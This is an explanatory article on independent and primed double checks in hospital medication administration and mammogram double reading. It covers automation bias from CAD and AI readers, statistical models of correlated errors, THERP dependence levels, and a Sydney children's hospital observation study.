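# Independent and shared double checks of computer-aided decisions in medicine

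## What an independent double check is

An independent double check is a safety procedure in which two people each complete the whole check without first learning what the other found or expects. Hospitals use it mostly for medicines that can do serious harm. Breast screening programmes do something similar when two trained readers examine the same X-ray images. Many second checks in both fields involve two people but are not independent in this sense.

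Suppose a doctor has ordered insulin on a scale that gives a number of units for each range of blood glucose. The nurse preparing the dose looks up the patient's reading, follows the wrong row of the scale and draws up 5 units instead of 3. She shows a colleague the syringe and the vial and asks, "This is 5 units of insulin, can you check it?" The colleague reads the label on the vial, sees the plunger at 5 and agrees. Both match what she told him, so he has no reason to open the order and doesn't find her mistake.

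Suppose instead that the first nurse asks for a second check of the same insulin dose without saying what she calculated. Her colleague opens the order, finds the patient's glucose reading and uses the scale to calculate a dose of 3 units. He looks at the syringe only after that, and it holds 5 units. One of them has made a mistake, and they can go back to the scale before the patient gets any insulin.

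### Checking a medicine

The spoken request is an example from *Independent Double Checks*, a 2019 article by the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American non-profit. ISMP regards it as ineffective because it is a *primed double check*, in which the first person tells or shows the second what to confirm, such as the drug name or the calculated dose. Priming can lead to confirmation bias, since a checker who expects a certain result is likely to see it even when there is an error. In ISMP's example of the proper procedure, a pharmacist recalculates a chemotherapy dose, prepares the syringe and compares it with the order. A nurse then recalculates the dose from the order and compares her result with the syringe.

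*Double checking the administration of medicines* (Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara, 2012) applies the same condition to calculations, where the second person has to reach a result without knowing any earlier one. It also notes that staff in pharmacy departments often leave the items in a separate area, so that the check happens at another time and place.

Other sources use the term more loosely. Ramasamy, Baysari and colleagues (2013) report in *Double-checking medication administration* that no universal definition exists. They cite a New South Wales policy that requires a prescriber to "check" a medicine that a nurse has prepared but does not explain what the check involves. Pfeiffer (2020) describes a procedure in which one nurse reads the prescription aloud while the other compares it with the label. The second nurse then reads the label aloud while the first compares it with the prescription.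 Neither nurse completes the whole check alone, because each compares one document with what the other reads aloud.

Independence also has to hold for every step, which is probably one reason nurses on real wards seldom achieve it. A nurse who works out the dose from the order but takes a colleague's word for the patient's name has not independently checked the patient's identity.

Most lists of steps start from the *five rights*: the right patient, drug, dose, route (such as by mouth or into a vein) and time. Grissinger (2010), in *The Five Rights*, notes that lethal mistakes have happened even when staff were confident that they had verified these. Judy Smetzer of ISMP, quoted by the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), objects that the rights are broad goals and give staff no procedure for reaching them. The corresponding questions in ISMP's own checklist are comparisons with the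 prescriber's order, and a dose can fully match the order and still be wrong for the patient. ISMP therefore wants checkers to ask also whether the drug fits the diagnosis and whether the dose fits the patient's weight, age and laboratory values.

An independent double check takes up the time of two qualified people, and ISMP advises hospitals to reserve it for a few high-risk tasks, vulnerable patients and *high-alert medications*. ISMP's *High-Alert Medications in Acute Care Settings* (2024) defines high-alert medications as drugs with a heightened risk of significant harm when used in error. Insulin, heparin, opioids and chemotherapy are standard examples. Mistakes with these drugs may be no more common than with others, but the consequences are worse. ISMP does not recommend an independent double check for every high-alert medication.

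### Reading a mammogram

A mammogram is an X-ray image of the breast. Screening programmes invite healthy women for one at regular intervals, in England every three years from about the age of 50 up to the 71st birthday. A trained reader looks at the images and decides whether to *recall* the woman, that is, to call her back for further tests. (English paperwork also has a category called "routine recall", which means nearly the opposite: the woman goes back to the normal three-yearly invitations.)

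In *double reading*, two trained readers each examine the same mammogram. American programmes mostly use one reader, while programmes elsewhere use two, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. England's national guidance on image reading, *Breast screening* (2024), requires double reading.

Whether the second reader sees the first reader's decision is a separate choice. The reading is *blinded* if the second reader cannot see it and *unblinded* if they can. In the English screening software, according to *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021), the first reader can select a blind option that shows the second reader the word "Entered" in place of the decision, but the second reader can change this setting during the session. Paper notes can also reveal the decision. Cooper and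 colleagues expect that to be rare because readers handle many cases under time pressure, though the national guidance lists it as a limitation of current systems.

Some Dutch papers call a second reading "independent" even when it is unblinded, meaning the second reader knows the first reader's opinion. In the English guidance, an independent second reader is blind to the earlier outcome, and the sections below use the word only in that sense.

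If the two readers disagree, the case usually goes to *arbitration*, where a third reader or a panel settles it. English services may also arbitrate when the woman has mentioned a symptom or, to lower a high recall rate, when both readers report an abnormality. Arbitration can spare some women an unnecessary recall, but it cannot find a cancer that both readers missed in a symptom-free case, because the arbitrator never sees symptom-free cases that both readers passed as normal.

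*Interval cancers* are cancers that doctors diagnose between screening rounds, after a screen that led to no cancer diagnosis. According to the English guidance on counting them, also titled *Breast screening* (2024), about 9 of every 1,000 women screened have a cancer detected at screening and about 3 have an interval cancer.

Those figures illustrate two measures used in screening studies. *Sensitivity* is the share of women with cancer whose cancer the screen detects, here roughly 9 out of 12, or 75%. *Specificity* is the share of women without cancer whom the readers do not recall. If the readers also recalled 30 of the remaining 988 women, specificity would be 958 out of 988, or 97%. A reader can raise sensitivity simply by recalling more women, but this lowers specificity, so neither number means much without the other. Sensitivity also depends on how long researchers wait for interval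 cancers to appear. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) point out in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* that Swedish figures look low beside a benchmark with one year of follow-up because the Swedish follow-up lasts two years and includes more missed cancers.

### Where a computer comes in

Software can contribute to a check at several points. The oldest arrangement in mammography is the *prompt*, which the reader sees while deciding. Computer-aided detection (CAD), a name best kept for systems that predate deep learning, marks suspicious areas on the image, and newer AI programs can add a score. Smart infusion pumps on wards also give a kind of prompt, warning about or blocking doses and rates outside the limits set in their drug library.

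A *triage tool* determines how many people read an image. In one simulation in the systematic review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, examinations with an AI score of 3 or lower were treated as normal without a human reading, and the rest went to two readers. The researchers chose that cut-off in advance to exclude about half of the examinations.

The software can also serve as an *AI reader*, which gives its own recall decision in place of or in addition to a human reader's. That decision may count only under certain conditions. In one workflow from *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening*, the AI replaces the second reader only when it agrees with the first. If they disagree, a second human reads the case as usual.

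*Barcode medication administration* is the nearest hospital equivalent. A nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug, and software reports whether both match the electronic order. ISMP considers scanning more reliable than a manual double check for confirming drug, dose and patient. It thinks two people at the bedside may do better at checking pump settings and catching mixed-up infusion lines.

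The same AI program can fill any of these places, so readers of the research can learn little from its name about how a hospital uses it. EDITH, a British trial, will test whether most mammograms need only one specialist instead of two when AI tools are used, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*. NDTV's *Can AI Detect Breast Cancer Earlier?*, citing the BBC, reports that the AI grades the images before the specialists review them in one group and examines them after the human assessment in another. The order matters because a specialist who records a decision before the AI examines the images cannot have taken that decision from the software.

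### What two checkers can share

Two people who see the same information can reach the same wrong answer without speaking to each other.

| What both checkers see | Insulin dose | Mammogram |
|---|---|---|
| The first person's answer | "5 units", spoken aloud | The first reader's recall decision |
| The machine's output | A dose that the electronic record has calculated | Marks or a score from CAD or AI |
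| The source material | The order, the vial label, the glucose reading | The image |

In a *shared check*, both checkers see the same earlier answer or the same computer output. A check does not count as shared just because the checkers use some of the same source material, since this is true of nearly every double check.

A checker who sees the first person's answer before forming their own judgement risks *anchoring*, or staying too close to that answer. The second nurse may well look at the syringe, but he already has the number 5 in mind. Radiologists use a related term, "alliterative error", for when a radiologist reads an earlier report first and then tends to adopt the same position. Cooper and colleagues trace the term to a monograph by Smith.

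*Automation bias* occurs when a person accepts a machine's wrong output or misses something because the machine did not flag it. The second form is harder to notice because the reader of an unmarked image has no marked finding to question.

Keeping the two nurses from talking, or masking a field in the screening software, hides the first person's answer from the second, but both still rely on the same other information. Suppose the electronic record had calculated the insulin dose wrongly and displayed "5 units" beside the order. Two nurses in separate rooms could both copy it. Now suppose the record displayed no dose, but the doctor had entered the order for the wrong patient. Both nurses would use the scale correctly and get the same dose, for someone who should have had none. A barcode scanner would report a match, since it compares the wristband and the drug with that same order.

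ISMP distinguishes *endogenous* errors, which arise inside one person's head, from *exogenous* errors, which come from the surroundings. A second person will rarely repeat an endogenous error such as a slip in multiplication, but will often face the same confusing label or unclear order that caused an exogenous one. ISMP's general statement that two people working independently are unlikely to make the same mistake is therefore much more reliable for slips than for bad labels. Errors that two checkers make on the same cases more often than chance would produce are called *correlated errors*, and the more of them there are, the less a second check can add.

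In mammography, the image limits what a second reader can find. The English programme estimates that about 80% of women with interval cancers had no cancer visible on their previous screening mammogram. Another 13% had changes so subtle that most readers would not have detected them, and 7% had cancers that most readers would have caught. Blinding a second reader may help with the 7% and perhaps with some of the 13%, but not with the 80% whose images showed no cancer.

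Someone checking medicines is sometimes better placed, because they may have other information to consult. ISMP's extra questions about diagnosis and laboratory values draw on such information. For example, a nurse who asks whether the patient has a condition that calls for insulin can discover that the order was entered for the wrong person. Recalculating the dose from the order would not reveal that error.

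## Why overlapping errors reduce what a second check catches

A second checker is useful only for errors that the first checker missed, so the value of the check depends on how often both miss the same ones. Let m₁ be the share of errors that the first checker misses and m₂ the share that the second misses. If the two sets of misses are unrelated, the share that gets past both is m₁ × m₂. Two checkers who each miss 20% would then miss 4% together. In general there is one more term:

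**P(both miss) = m₁ × m₂ + covariance of their misses**

The formula comes from scoring each checker 1 for an error they miss and 0 for an error they catch. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both people miss, so its average is the joint miss rate. Covariance is by definition this average minus m₁ × m₂, so the joint miss rate equals m₁ × m₂ plus the covariance. The covariance is positive if the two checkers tend to miss the same errors and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses.

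Correlation, written ρ, puts the same quantity on an easier scale, where 0 means no relation. When both checkers have the same miss rate m, the covariance is ρ × m × (1 − m), and ρ = 1 means that they miss exactly the same errors. At a miss rate of 20% the covariance is 0.16 × ρ. Out of 1,000 errors, the first checker lets 200 through, and the second then does the following:

| Correlation | Both miss | Of the 200, the second checker catches |
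|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 160 |
| 0.3 | 8.8% | 112 |
| 0.5 | 12.0% | 80 |
| 1 | 20.0% | 0 |

A correlation of 0.5 halves the second checker's contribution, even though both miss rates are unchanged. The pair still catches more errors than one person working alone. The formula takes the two miss rates as given, but m₁ rises if the first checker takes less care because a colleague will look afterwards.

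### Hard cases produce overlap without any contact

Blinding the second checker removes the first checker's influence, which is one source of correlation between their misses. Their misses can still be correlated because some errors are harder to spot than others.

Suppose two blinded checkers each miss 5% of the errors in an easy half of the cases and 35% in a hard half, or 20% overall. Both miss 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of the errors in the easy half and 0.35 × 0.35, or 12.25%, in the hard half. The average is 6.25%, compared with the 4% expected if their misses were independent, and the correlation between their misses is about 0.14. The overlap is larger because a case the first checker gets wrong was probably hard. Seven out of eight of that checker's misses come from the hard half, so the second checker misses 31% of them instead of the usual 20%.

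This argument comes from software engineering. In the 1980s some engineers hoped to make critical programs safer by having separate teams write the same program and taking a vote among the versions' outputs. They assumed that teams who didn't communicate would produce programs that failed on unrelated inputs. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programs written independently need not fail independently. Their model gives each input a difficulty, the proportion of all the programs people might write that would fail on it. The chance that two randomly chosen programs both fail is the square of the average difficulty plus the *variance* of the difficulty, a measure of how much it differs between inputs. In the example above the variance is 0.15², or 2.25%, which is the gap between 4% and 6.25%.

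Variance is never negative, so in this model separate work can at best match the simple product, and only if every input is equally difficult. The difference can be large even when the average failure rate is low. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, a single program fails twice in 10,000 runs, and the designers want a majority vote to fail less than once in a billion. Five versions would be enough if the simple product held, but seventeen are needed with the varying difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee assumed.

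The best-known test supports the direction of the model's prediction. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million test cases. Versions failed together far more often than chance would predict. Yet groups of three that decided by majority were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions. Having several versions therefore still helped, though less than it would have if they had failed independently.

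Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* extends the argument from programs to any redundant components whose chance of failing varies with the conditions they meet. Mammograms vary greatly in how hard they are to read correctly. At the extreme are interval cancers that left nothing visible on the earlier image.

A second checker who finds different cases hard can reduce the overlap. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) replaced the single difficulty scale with a separate one for each method of writing the program, which turns the variance into a covariance. If the second checker in the earlier example instead misses 35% of the first half and 5% of the second, the reverse of the first checker's rates, both checkers miss 0.05 × 0.35, or 1.75%, of the cases in each half. This is better than the 4% they would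 both miss if their misses were unrelated.

That result is possible in theory, but it would be rash to count on it. Littlewood and Miller found a negative correlation in one set of experimental data, which Littlewood and colleagues call rather contrived. Littlewood and colleagues see no way at present to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application. Even if the correlation stays positive, the errors of somewhat different methods should still overlap less than those of identical methods of the same quality. On a ward, ISMP's extra questions about diagnosis and laboratory values can provide such a difference.

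### When both readers use the same machine

CAD software changes the calculation because it can help a reader on one case and mislead the same reader on the next. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) applies the software models to a single mammogram reader using CAD.

They began with CAD used as its makers intended, where the reader examines the films alone, then looks at the software's marks and goes back to anything new. Reader and software then act as two separate detectors, and the chance that neither notices a cancer is again the product of their individual chances of not noticing it, plus a covariance. The researchers doubted that readers keep to this order, since looking at films and marks together is quicker. They also pointed out that a reader can notice a marked cancer and still judge it harmless.

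Their second model drops these assumptions and asks only how often the reader fails when the software is right and how often when it is wrong:

**P(reader misses) = P(miss if machine right) × P(machine right) + P(miss if machine wrong) × P(machine wrong)**

The paper illustrates this with figures for easy and difficult cancers. On easy ones, the software fails 7% of the time, and the reader misses 14% when it is right and 18% when it is wrong. On difficult ones, the software fails 41% of the time, and the reader misses 40% when it is right and 90% when it is wrong. If nine cancers in ten are easy, the reader misses 18.9% overall. Cutting the software's failures on easy cancers to a tenth lowers this only to 18.7%. The same improvement on difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1%, even though they are only a tenth of the total. It helps more there because the reader's miss rate on difficult cancers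 is 50 percentage points higher when the software is wrong, compared with 4 points higher on easy ones.

Strigini and colleagues left pairs of readers with CAD for later work, but the same method extends to them. In an example with invented figures, an unaided reader misses 20% of cancers. The machine is right on 90% of cancers, and an aided reader misses 10% of those. The machine is wrong on the other 10%, and an aided reader misses 60% of those. An aided reader therefore misses 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 60% = 15% of cancers on average, fewer than an unaided reader.

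| Pair of readers | Both miss, machine right | Both miss, machine wrong | Both miss, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both unaided | 4% | 4% | 4.0% |
| Both aided | 1% | 36% | 4.5% |
| One aided, one unaided | 2% | 12% | 3.0% |

When both readers use the machine, each reads better individually, but the pair does slightly worse. The machine's mistakes mislead both readers at once, so four-fifths of the cancers that the aided pair misses are ones the machine got wrong. A pair with only one aided reader does best, even though the unaided reader is weaker. Littlewood and colleagues similarly point out that, in programs, two inferior but dissimilar methods can sometimes beat two better ones that fail in similar ways.

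The ranking assumes that the readers do not see each other's decisions and that, given whether the machine was right, their misses are independent. It also assumes that an unaided reader misses 20% of cancers whether or not the machine is right, and that one reader's objection is enough to catch the cancer. A real screening programme might not meet these assumptions. For example, if the unaided reader could see the aided reader's decision, the machine's mistake could influence both readers.

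A better machine can reverse the result. If it is wrong on only 2% of cancers and nothing else changes, two aided readers both miss 1.7% of cancers, against 2.2% for the mixed pair. The two pairs miss the same share when the machine is wrong on 4%. But readers may well trust a better machine more. Suppose it is wrong on 4% and aided readers now miss 90% of those cancers instead of 60%. The aided pair then misses 4.2% of all cancers and the mixed pair 2.6%. Strigini and colleagues considered whether trust would grow in this way and thought it uncertain in screening, where cancers are so rare that readers may never notice that the software has improved.

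The benefit of a second check also depends on which cancers the machine gets wrong. In the earlier example, the machine is wrong on 10% of cancers. If those cancers are also hard for people, an unaided reader might miss 56% of them and 16% of the rest, which is still 20% overall. Two unaided readers would now both miss 5.4% of cancers and the mixed pair would miss 4.8%, while the aided pair would still miss 4.5%, making it the best of the three. The unaided reader adds little to the mixed pair because that reader also misses most of the cancers the machine gets wrong.

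This last case also shows why such figures from real data are hard to interpret. Strigini and colleagues warn that a mixture of easy and hard cases can produce a large gap between a reader's two miss rates, even if the software has influenced no one. For example, if an aided reader misses 60% of the cancers that the machine missed, but unaided readers miss 56% of the same cancers, the machine has done very little harm. Separating the software's influence from the difficulty of the cases requires a comparison with unaided reading of the same images, which experiments with deliberately wrong suggestions can supply.

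### The THERP levels of dependence

Nuclear engineers faced this problem early because they had to estimate the chance that an operator's mistake would follow an earlier one. The *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis with Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1983) sets out the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). An analyst starts with k, the chance of failing at the second task if the first has no bearing on it. The analyst then picks one of five levels of dependence by judging how closely the tasks are related and how near they are in time and place. Each level has a formula for the chance of failing at the second task given a failure at the first.

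| Dependence | Second fails after first has failed | With k = 10% | Both fail, if the first also fails 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 10% | 1.0% |
| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 14.5% | 1.45% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 22.9% | 2.3% |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% |

The three middle formulas are weighted averages of k and certain failure, with weights of 5%, 14.3% and 50% on certain failure. When both people have the same basic error rate, that weight equals the correlation ρ from the start of this section. The blinded checkers with easy and hard cases had a correlation of 0.14, close to the 14.3% weight for moderate dependence, even though they had not communicated.

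Even for careful staff, if k is 1 in 1,000 and dependence is low, the formulas give a 5.1% chance of a second failure after a first, about fifty times the basic rate. When errors are rare, nearly all of the joint risk comes from dependence, so the choice of dependence level matters far more than a precise estimate of k.

These weights rest on expert judgement. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, say that the handbook gave no documented technical basis for them and recommended revising them once data became available. Analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades. Yang and Park made a first attempt to estimate the weights, using student operators who started up a simulated reactor. Across the eight pairs of actions they tabulate, the weight ranged from about 20% to 100%. But each figure rests on only one or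 two trials in which both actions failed, and the actions were successive steps in a procedure, not a task followed by someone else's check. The study shows that dependence can be measured, but it gives little reason to prefer any particular weight for two nurses.

THERP also has no level for negative dependence, where one error makes the next less likely. Herberger and Boring raise this possibility in *Human Failure Event Dependence*. For example, a nurse who has just noticed a colleague's slip may slow down for the rest of the round. The scale is still useful for testing claims about double checking. Anyone who multiplies two error rates together has assumed zero dependence, the top row of the table, and should be able to justify that assumption. But Watson and Sides find in *Check Mate* that confidence in two-person and independent checks persists across high-hazard industries despite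 a lack of evidence for them.

### What happens when the checkers disagree

So far we have assumed that an error is caught if either person notices it. Some reactor protection systems work this way, with two separate channels monitoring the plant and either one able to shut it down. The equivalent rule for a mammogram is to recall the woman if either reader wants to. This rule results in the fewest missed cancers, but it also means recalling women for either reader's false alarms.

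Under the opposite rule, a woman is recalled only if both readers want to recall her. A cancer is then missed if either reader misses it, so the miss rate is m₁ + m₂ minus the joint miss rate. If disagreements go to arbitration, the miss rate is between those of the two rules.

In this example, 120 of 10,000 women have cancer. Each reader misses 20% of the cancers and wrongly recalls 5% of the healthy women. The arbitrator, who sees only the disagreements, makes mistakes at the same rates. These error rates are again invented, and the correlation in the table applies to both misses and false alarms.

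| Rule | Cancers missed, ρ = 0 | Healthy women recalled, ρ = 0 | Cancers missed, ρ = 0.3 | Healthy women recalled, ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall if either reader wants to | 5 | 963 | 11 | 823 |
| Recall only if both want to | 43 | 25 | 37 | 165 |
| Arbitrate disagreements | 12 | 72 | 16 | 198 |

With unrelated errors, switching from the "either" rule to arbitration leads to about 7 more missed cancers but spares nearly 900 healthy women a recall. That explains the appeal of arbitration in screening, where almost everyone is healthy. Correlated errors make the pair behave more like one reader under all three rules. Under the "both" rule, this reduces missed cancers, because readers who agree more often also agree more often on the cancers they find. A study that reports only the cancers a pair found therefore cannot show how much the second reader contributed, unless it also gives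 the rule for disagreements and the number of recalls.

Assuming that the arbitrator makes mistakes at the usual rates is probably generous, since cases that divide two trained readers are likely to be harder than average. For some cases, a majority vote is also more likely to be wrong than a single opinion. Eckhardt and Lee considered inputs on which 60% of programs fail, and a majority of three programs gets such an input wrong 65% of the time. The same applies to subtle cancers that most readers would overlook. If 60% of readers would miss such a cancer, arbitration between equally skilled readers would miss it slightly more often than a single reader would, while recalling the patient when either reader is suspicious would miss it only 36% of the time.

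On a ward, by contrast, a false alarm over a syringe usually takes the two nurses only a few minutes to check against the order, so it makes sense to stop whenever either of them objects. But if the nurse who is right gives way to a more confident colleague, the error reaches the patient even though one of them had found it. The joint miss rate is therefore the lowest share of errors a pair can let through, and the actual share rises whenever the pair doesn't act on a correct objection.

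## A Sydney children's hospital where most double checks were not independent

In 2016, researchers led by Johanna Westbrook of Macquarie University spent 22 weeks on nine wards of a children's hospital in Sydney, where they watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. They published the results online in 2020. The hospital's policy required an independent double check for most doses. The nurses nearly always asked a colleague to check, but the two hardly ever checked independently.

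### The policy and how observers classed each check

The policy made checks optional for medicines that staff regarded as lower-risk, such as creams, vitamins, oral antibiotics and inhaled drugs. For the rest, a second nurse had to verify the order, the dose for the child's weight, the time of the last dose, the drug and any diluent, the calculation, the prepared medicine and the child's identity. The first nurse had to be present, but neither nurse could tell the other any details before or during the check. A flow chart set out their roles.

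Seven trained observers with nursing or pharmacy qualifications shadowed the nurses. They classed a check as independent only if the nurses did every visible step independently: comparing the medicine with the chart, checking the amount in the syringe and checking the final preparation. They ignored the identity check when classifying checks. If one nurse gave the other a detail at any step, the check was primed, and if the nurses left out a step, it was incomplete. "Primed" therefore covers both nurses who heard only the drug's name and nurses who heard the whole answer, and the researchers could not test whether the amount of priming mattered.

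The observers had no access to the medication charts. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose later compared the observers' records with the charts. Any departure from the order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy counted as an error, except a dose at the wrong time. The reviewer treated the order as correct, so the error count leaves out any benefit from a second nurse catching a doctor's mistake in the order.

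### Mandatory checks made no clear difference

The policy required a check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses checked 36 of these independently (1.0%) and 3,296 with priming (92.5%). For the other 231 (6.5%), they did an incomplete check or none. The researchers combined the independent checks with the primed ones and counted incomplete checks as no check.

| What nurses did | Doses | Errors per 100 doses | Doses with any error | Doses with a potentially moderate or serious error |
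|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory check, completed | 3,332 | 72 | 40.5% | 11.3% |
| Mandatory check, missed or incomplete | 231 | 71 | 42.4% | 13.4% |
| Optional check, completed | 416 | 29 | 26.2% | 7.5% |
| Optional check, missed or incomplete | 1,161 | 37 | 33.7% | 6.6% |

The rates per 100 doses look alarming partly because one dose can involve several errors. Most doses with an error had only minor errors.

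The researchers then calculated an odds ratio, which divides the odds of an error with a check by the odds without one. A ratio below 1 means the odds of an error were lower with a check. They adjusted for 13 characteristics of the patient, the nurse and the circumstances, including experience, interruptions and the route of the drug. The ratio for mandatory checks was 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). Westbrook and colleagues concluded that primed checks gave these children no safety benefit over a single check.

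That conclusion is stronger than the data support. Only 231 doses went without a full mandatory check, and the interval runs from a one-third reduction in the odds of an error to a one-fifth increase. The nurses also decided which checks to skip. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites interviews in which Dutch nurses said they deliberately skipped checks when the risk seemed low or they felt confident. If Sydney nurses did the same, the unchecked doses were safer from the start, which would hide some of the benefit of checking.

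### Optional checks went with fewer errors

Nurses asked for a second check on 416 of the 1,577 doses that did not require one. Only seven of these checks were independent. Even so, errors were less likely with a second check (odds ratio 0.71, 0.54 to 0.95), and their potential severity was lower (odds ratio 0.75, 0.57 to 0.99). These results count against the view that priming makes a second check worthless.

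One possible explanation is that nurses were good at choosing which doses to have checked. Those with less than two years' experience asked for optional checks most often, and Westbrook and colleagues suggest that they did so when they felt unsure. If so, the checked doses were riskier to begin with, and 0.71 understates the benefit of checking. But nurses also asked more often when they were not multitasking, and nurses who take the trouble to find a colleague may be more careful in general. That would make checking look more effective than it is. The adjustment covered experience and multitasking, but not the drug or the nurse's confidence.

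The drugs for which checks were optional were also simpler, with about half the error rate of the others. This explains why both optional groups did better than both mandatory ones, but not why checked doses did better than unchecked ones within the optional group. The nurses do not seem to have chosen the easiest doses for checking, since they asked for checks more often on drugs not given by mouth.

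Simpler doses may also have made checks more effective. A colleague can see at a glance that a cup holds two tablets instead of one, even after hearing the answer. An infusion can go wrong after the check, when a nurse sets the rate. The study counted wrong rates as errors, but the researchers' summary of the policy does not list the rate among the items to verify. Nearly 30% of the doses with a completed mandatory check were given intravenously, compared with none of those with an optional check.

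The gain came from dose errors, which fell from 29.0 per 100 unchecked doses to 17.3 per 100 checked ones. That drop was larger than the difference in total errors between the groups, so other kinds of error must have been somewhat more common among the checked doses. Before adjustment, the share of doses with a potentially moderate or serious error was no lower with a check (7.5%) than without one (6.6%). The optional checks seem to have prevented mostly minor errors.

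The gap between the odds ratios for mandatory and optional checks could also easily have arisen by chance, and the interval for mandatory checks includes 0.71. A small benefit from primed checks in both groups fits the data about as well as a benefit in one group and none in the other.

### Too few independent checks to compare

The observers saw 43 independent checks, 36 of them mandatory. About 40% of the doses with a mandatory check had an error, so if independence made no difference, 14 or 15 of the 36 doses would be expected to have one, and chance could produce anything from about 9 to 20. Independent checking would have had to prevent around 40% of the errors for its effect to be distinguishable from chance. Even then, the difference might have arisen because the few pairs who followed the policy fully were unusually careful nurses.

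Westbrook and colleagues therefore said that the value of independent checks remained unknown. But in *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (2026), an opinion article calling for an end to mandatory double checks, Westbrook writes that the Sydney results confirmed ISMP's warning about confirmation bias. The study could not confirm this because it did not compare primed checks with independent ones. If mandatory checks had no effect, the cause could have been priming, nurses checking by rote, or errors that no second nurse would have noticed. Evidence on independent checks comes mainly from simulations. In one of these, *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking in medication administration error detection?* (2026), independent checks helped experienced nurses but not early-career nurses.

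### What the checks cost

A check took an average of 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time. The average was 7.9 minutes for intravenous drugs and 5.5 minutes for others. The hospital gave about 1,800 doses a day and required a check for 69% of them, so second nurses spent about 133 hours a day on checking. At A$55.21 an hour, this time cost A$7,344 a day, or about A$2.7 million a year. These figures exclude the time nurses spent looking for a colleague.

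In her 2026 article, Westbrook gives higher figures of about 300 hours a day and A$4.5 million a year for a hospital that gives more than 3,000 doses a day. She cites the same study but does not explain the difference. The lower figures are safer to use because the researchers show how they calculated them, although they timed only 803 checks and described the result as a broad indication.

If checking caused the entire difference among the optional doses, a hundred checks would take roughly nine hours and prevent about eight errors, most of them minor. That is more than an hour of a nurse's time per error, which might be worthwhile for a drug like insulin, where a single error can kill.

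### Why nurses tell each other the answer

Sutherland, Phipps and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, saw much the same thing on three children's wards in the north of England, where Sutherland, a pharmacist, spent 230 hours observing staff and families. Most medicines officially needed an independent second check, but nurses completed very few of these checks. One nurse said that usually a colleague shows you the bottle, says that it is paracetamol and that she wants 3 ml, and you say yes or no.

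The wards required two registered nurses to sign for a medicine, and a primed check was the quickest way to get the second signature. Nurses said they lacked the staff and time to do more. Some also thought an independent check was pointless when they knew the drug and the patient. One said a dose she had given for three shifts had been right on Wednesday and was still right. Her reasoning holds for the order and the calculation, which carry over between shifts, but not for the syringe, because someone has to fill a new one each time.

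The review by Zhao and colleagues covers 14 studies and lists similar obstacles, including interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and the lack of a free colleague. In one of those studies, a British survey of 48 children's nurses, 85% named interruptions as a barrier and 65% named the lack of a second nurse. These obstacles explain missed checks better than primed ones, because a nurse who primes a colleague has already found someone to do the check. Telling the colleague the answer does still save time, though.

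Lack of time is probably only part of the explanation. ISMP cites a 2016 study in which only a quarter of practitioners thought independence essential to a double check, and three-quarters preferred to do the check together. After reviewing several incidents, ISMP Canada was concerned that practitioners did not understand how an independent double check differs from any other. Hospital policies can add to the confusion. *Procedural and documentation variations in intravenous infusion administration*, a study of 16 English hospital trusts, describes one trust that intended the second signature to confirm the patient, the drug and the pump settings, while its nurses thought they were confirming only what was in the bag or syringe.

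The Sydney policy spelled out what independence meant, so vague wording cannot explain the result there, though some nurses may not have read the policy. Westbrook and colleagues report that a cancer centre in Singapore also tried to reinforce independent checking and failed. It then dropped the mandatory check, which staff had come to see as a "ritualistic chant". Incident reports showed six to eight errors a year before the change and four a year after, but such reports miss too many errors to show whether the change was safe.

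Independent checking is difficult partly because of the task itself. Pfeiffer, Zimmermann and Schwappach (2020), in *What are we doing when we double check?*, distinguish calculating a dose from comparing two pieces of information. A second nurse can calculate a dose without knowing the first result. But to compare a label with an order, she has to read one of them first, which tells her what to expect from the other. Pfeiffer and colleagues conclude that a comparison can never be fully independent, and they would replace the term "primed check" with a description of how each procedure limits confirmation bias. On this view, the Sydney observers judged nurses by a standard that suits some steps better than others. Still, a nurse can at least avoid announcing the answer to the second nurse, and the Sydney nurses usually announced it.

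Calculation is therefore the step nurses can most easily check independently, but they often don't. In *Paediatric nurses' adherence to the double-checking process during medication administration*, Alsulami, Choonara and Conroy (2014) observed 2,000 doses in a British children's hospital. Nurses double-checked 11 of the 15 steps at least 90% of the time, but they checked the dose calculation independently only 30% of the time.

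Education combined with reminders, or audits based on barcode records, raised adherence in some of the studies that Zhao and colleagues reviewed. But researchers often counted a documented second check as adherence whether or not the nurses had worked independently, and the Sydney wards were already doing well by that measure.

### The dispute over the evidence

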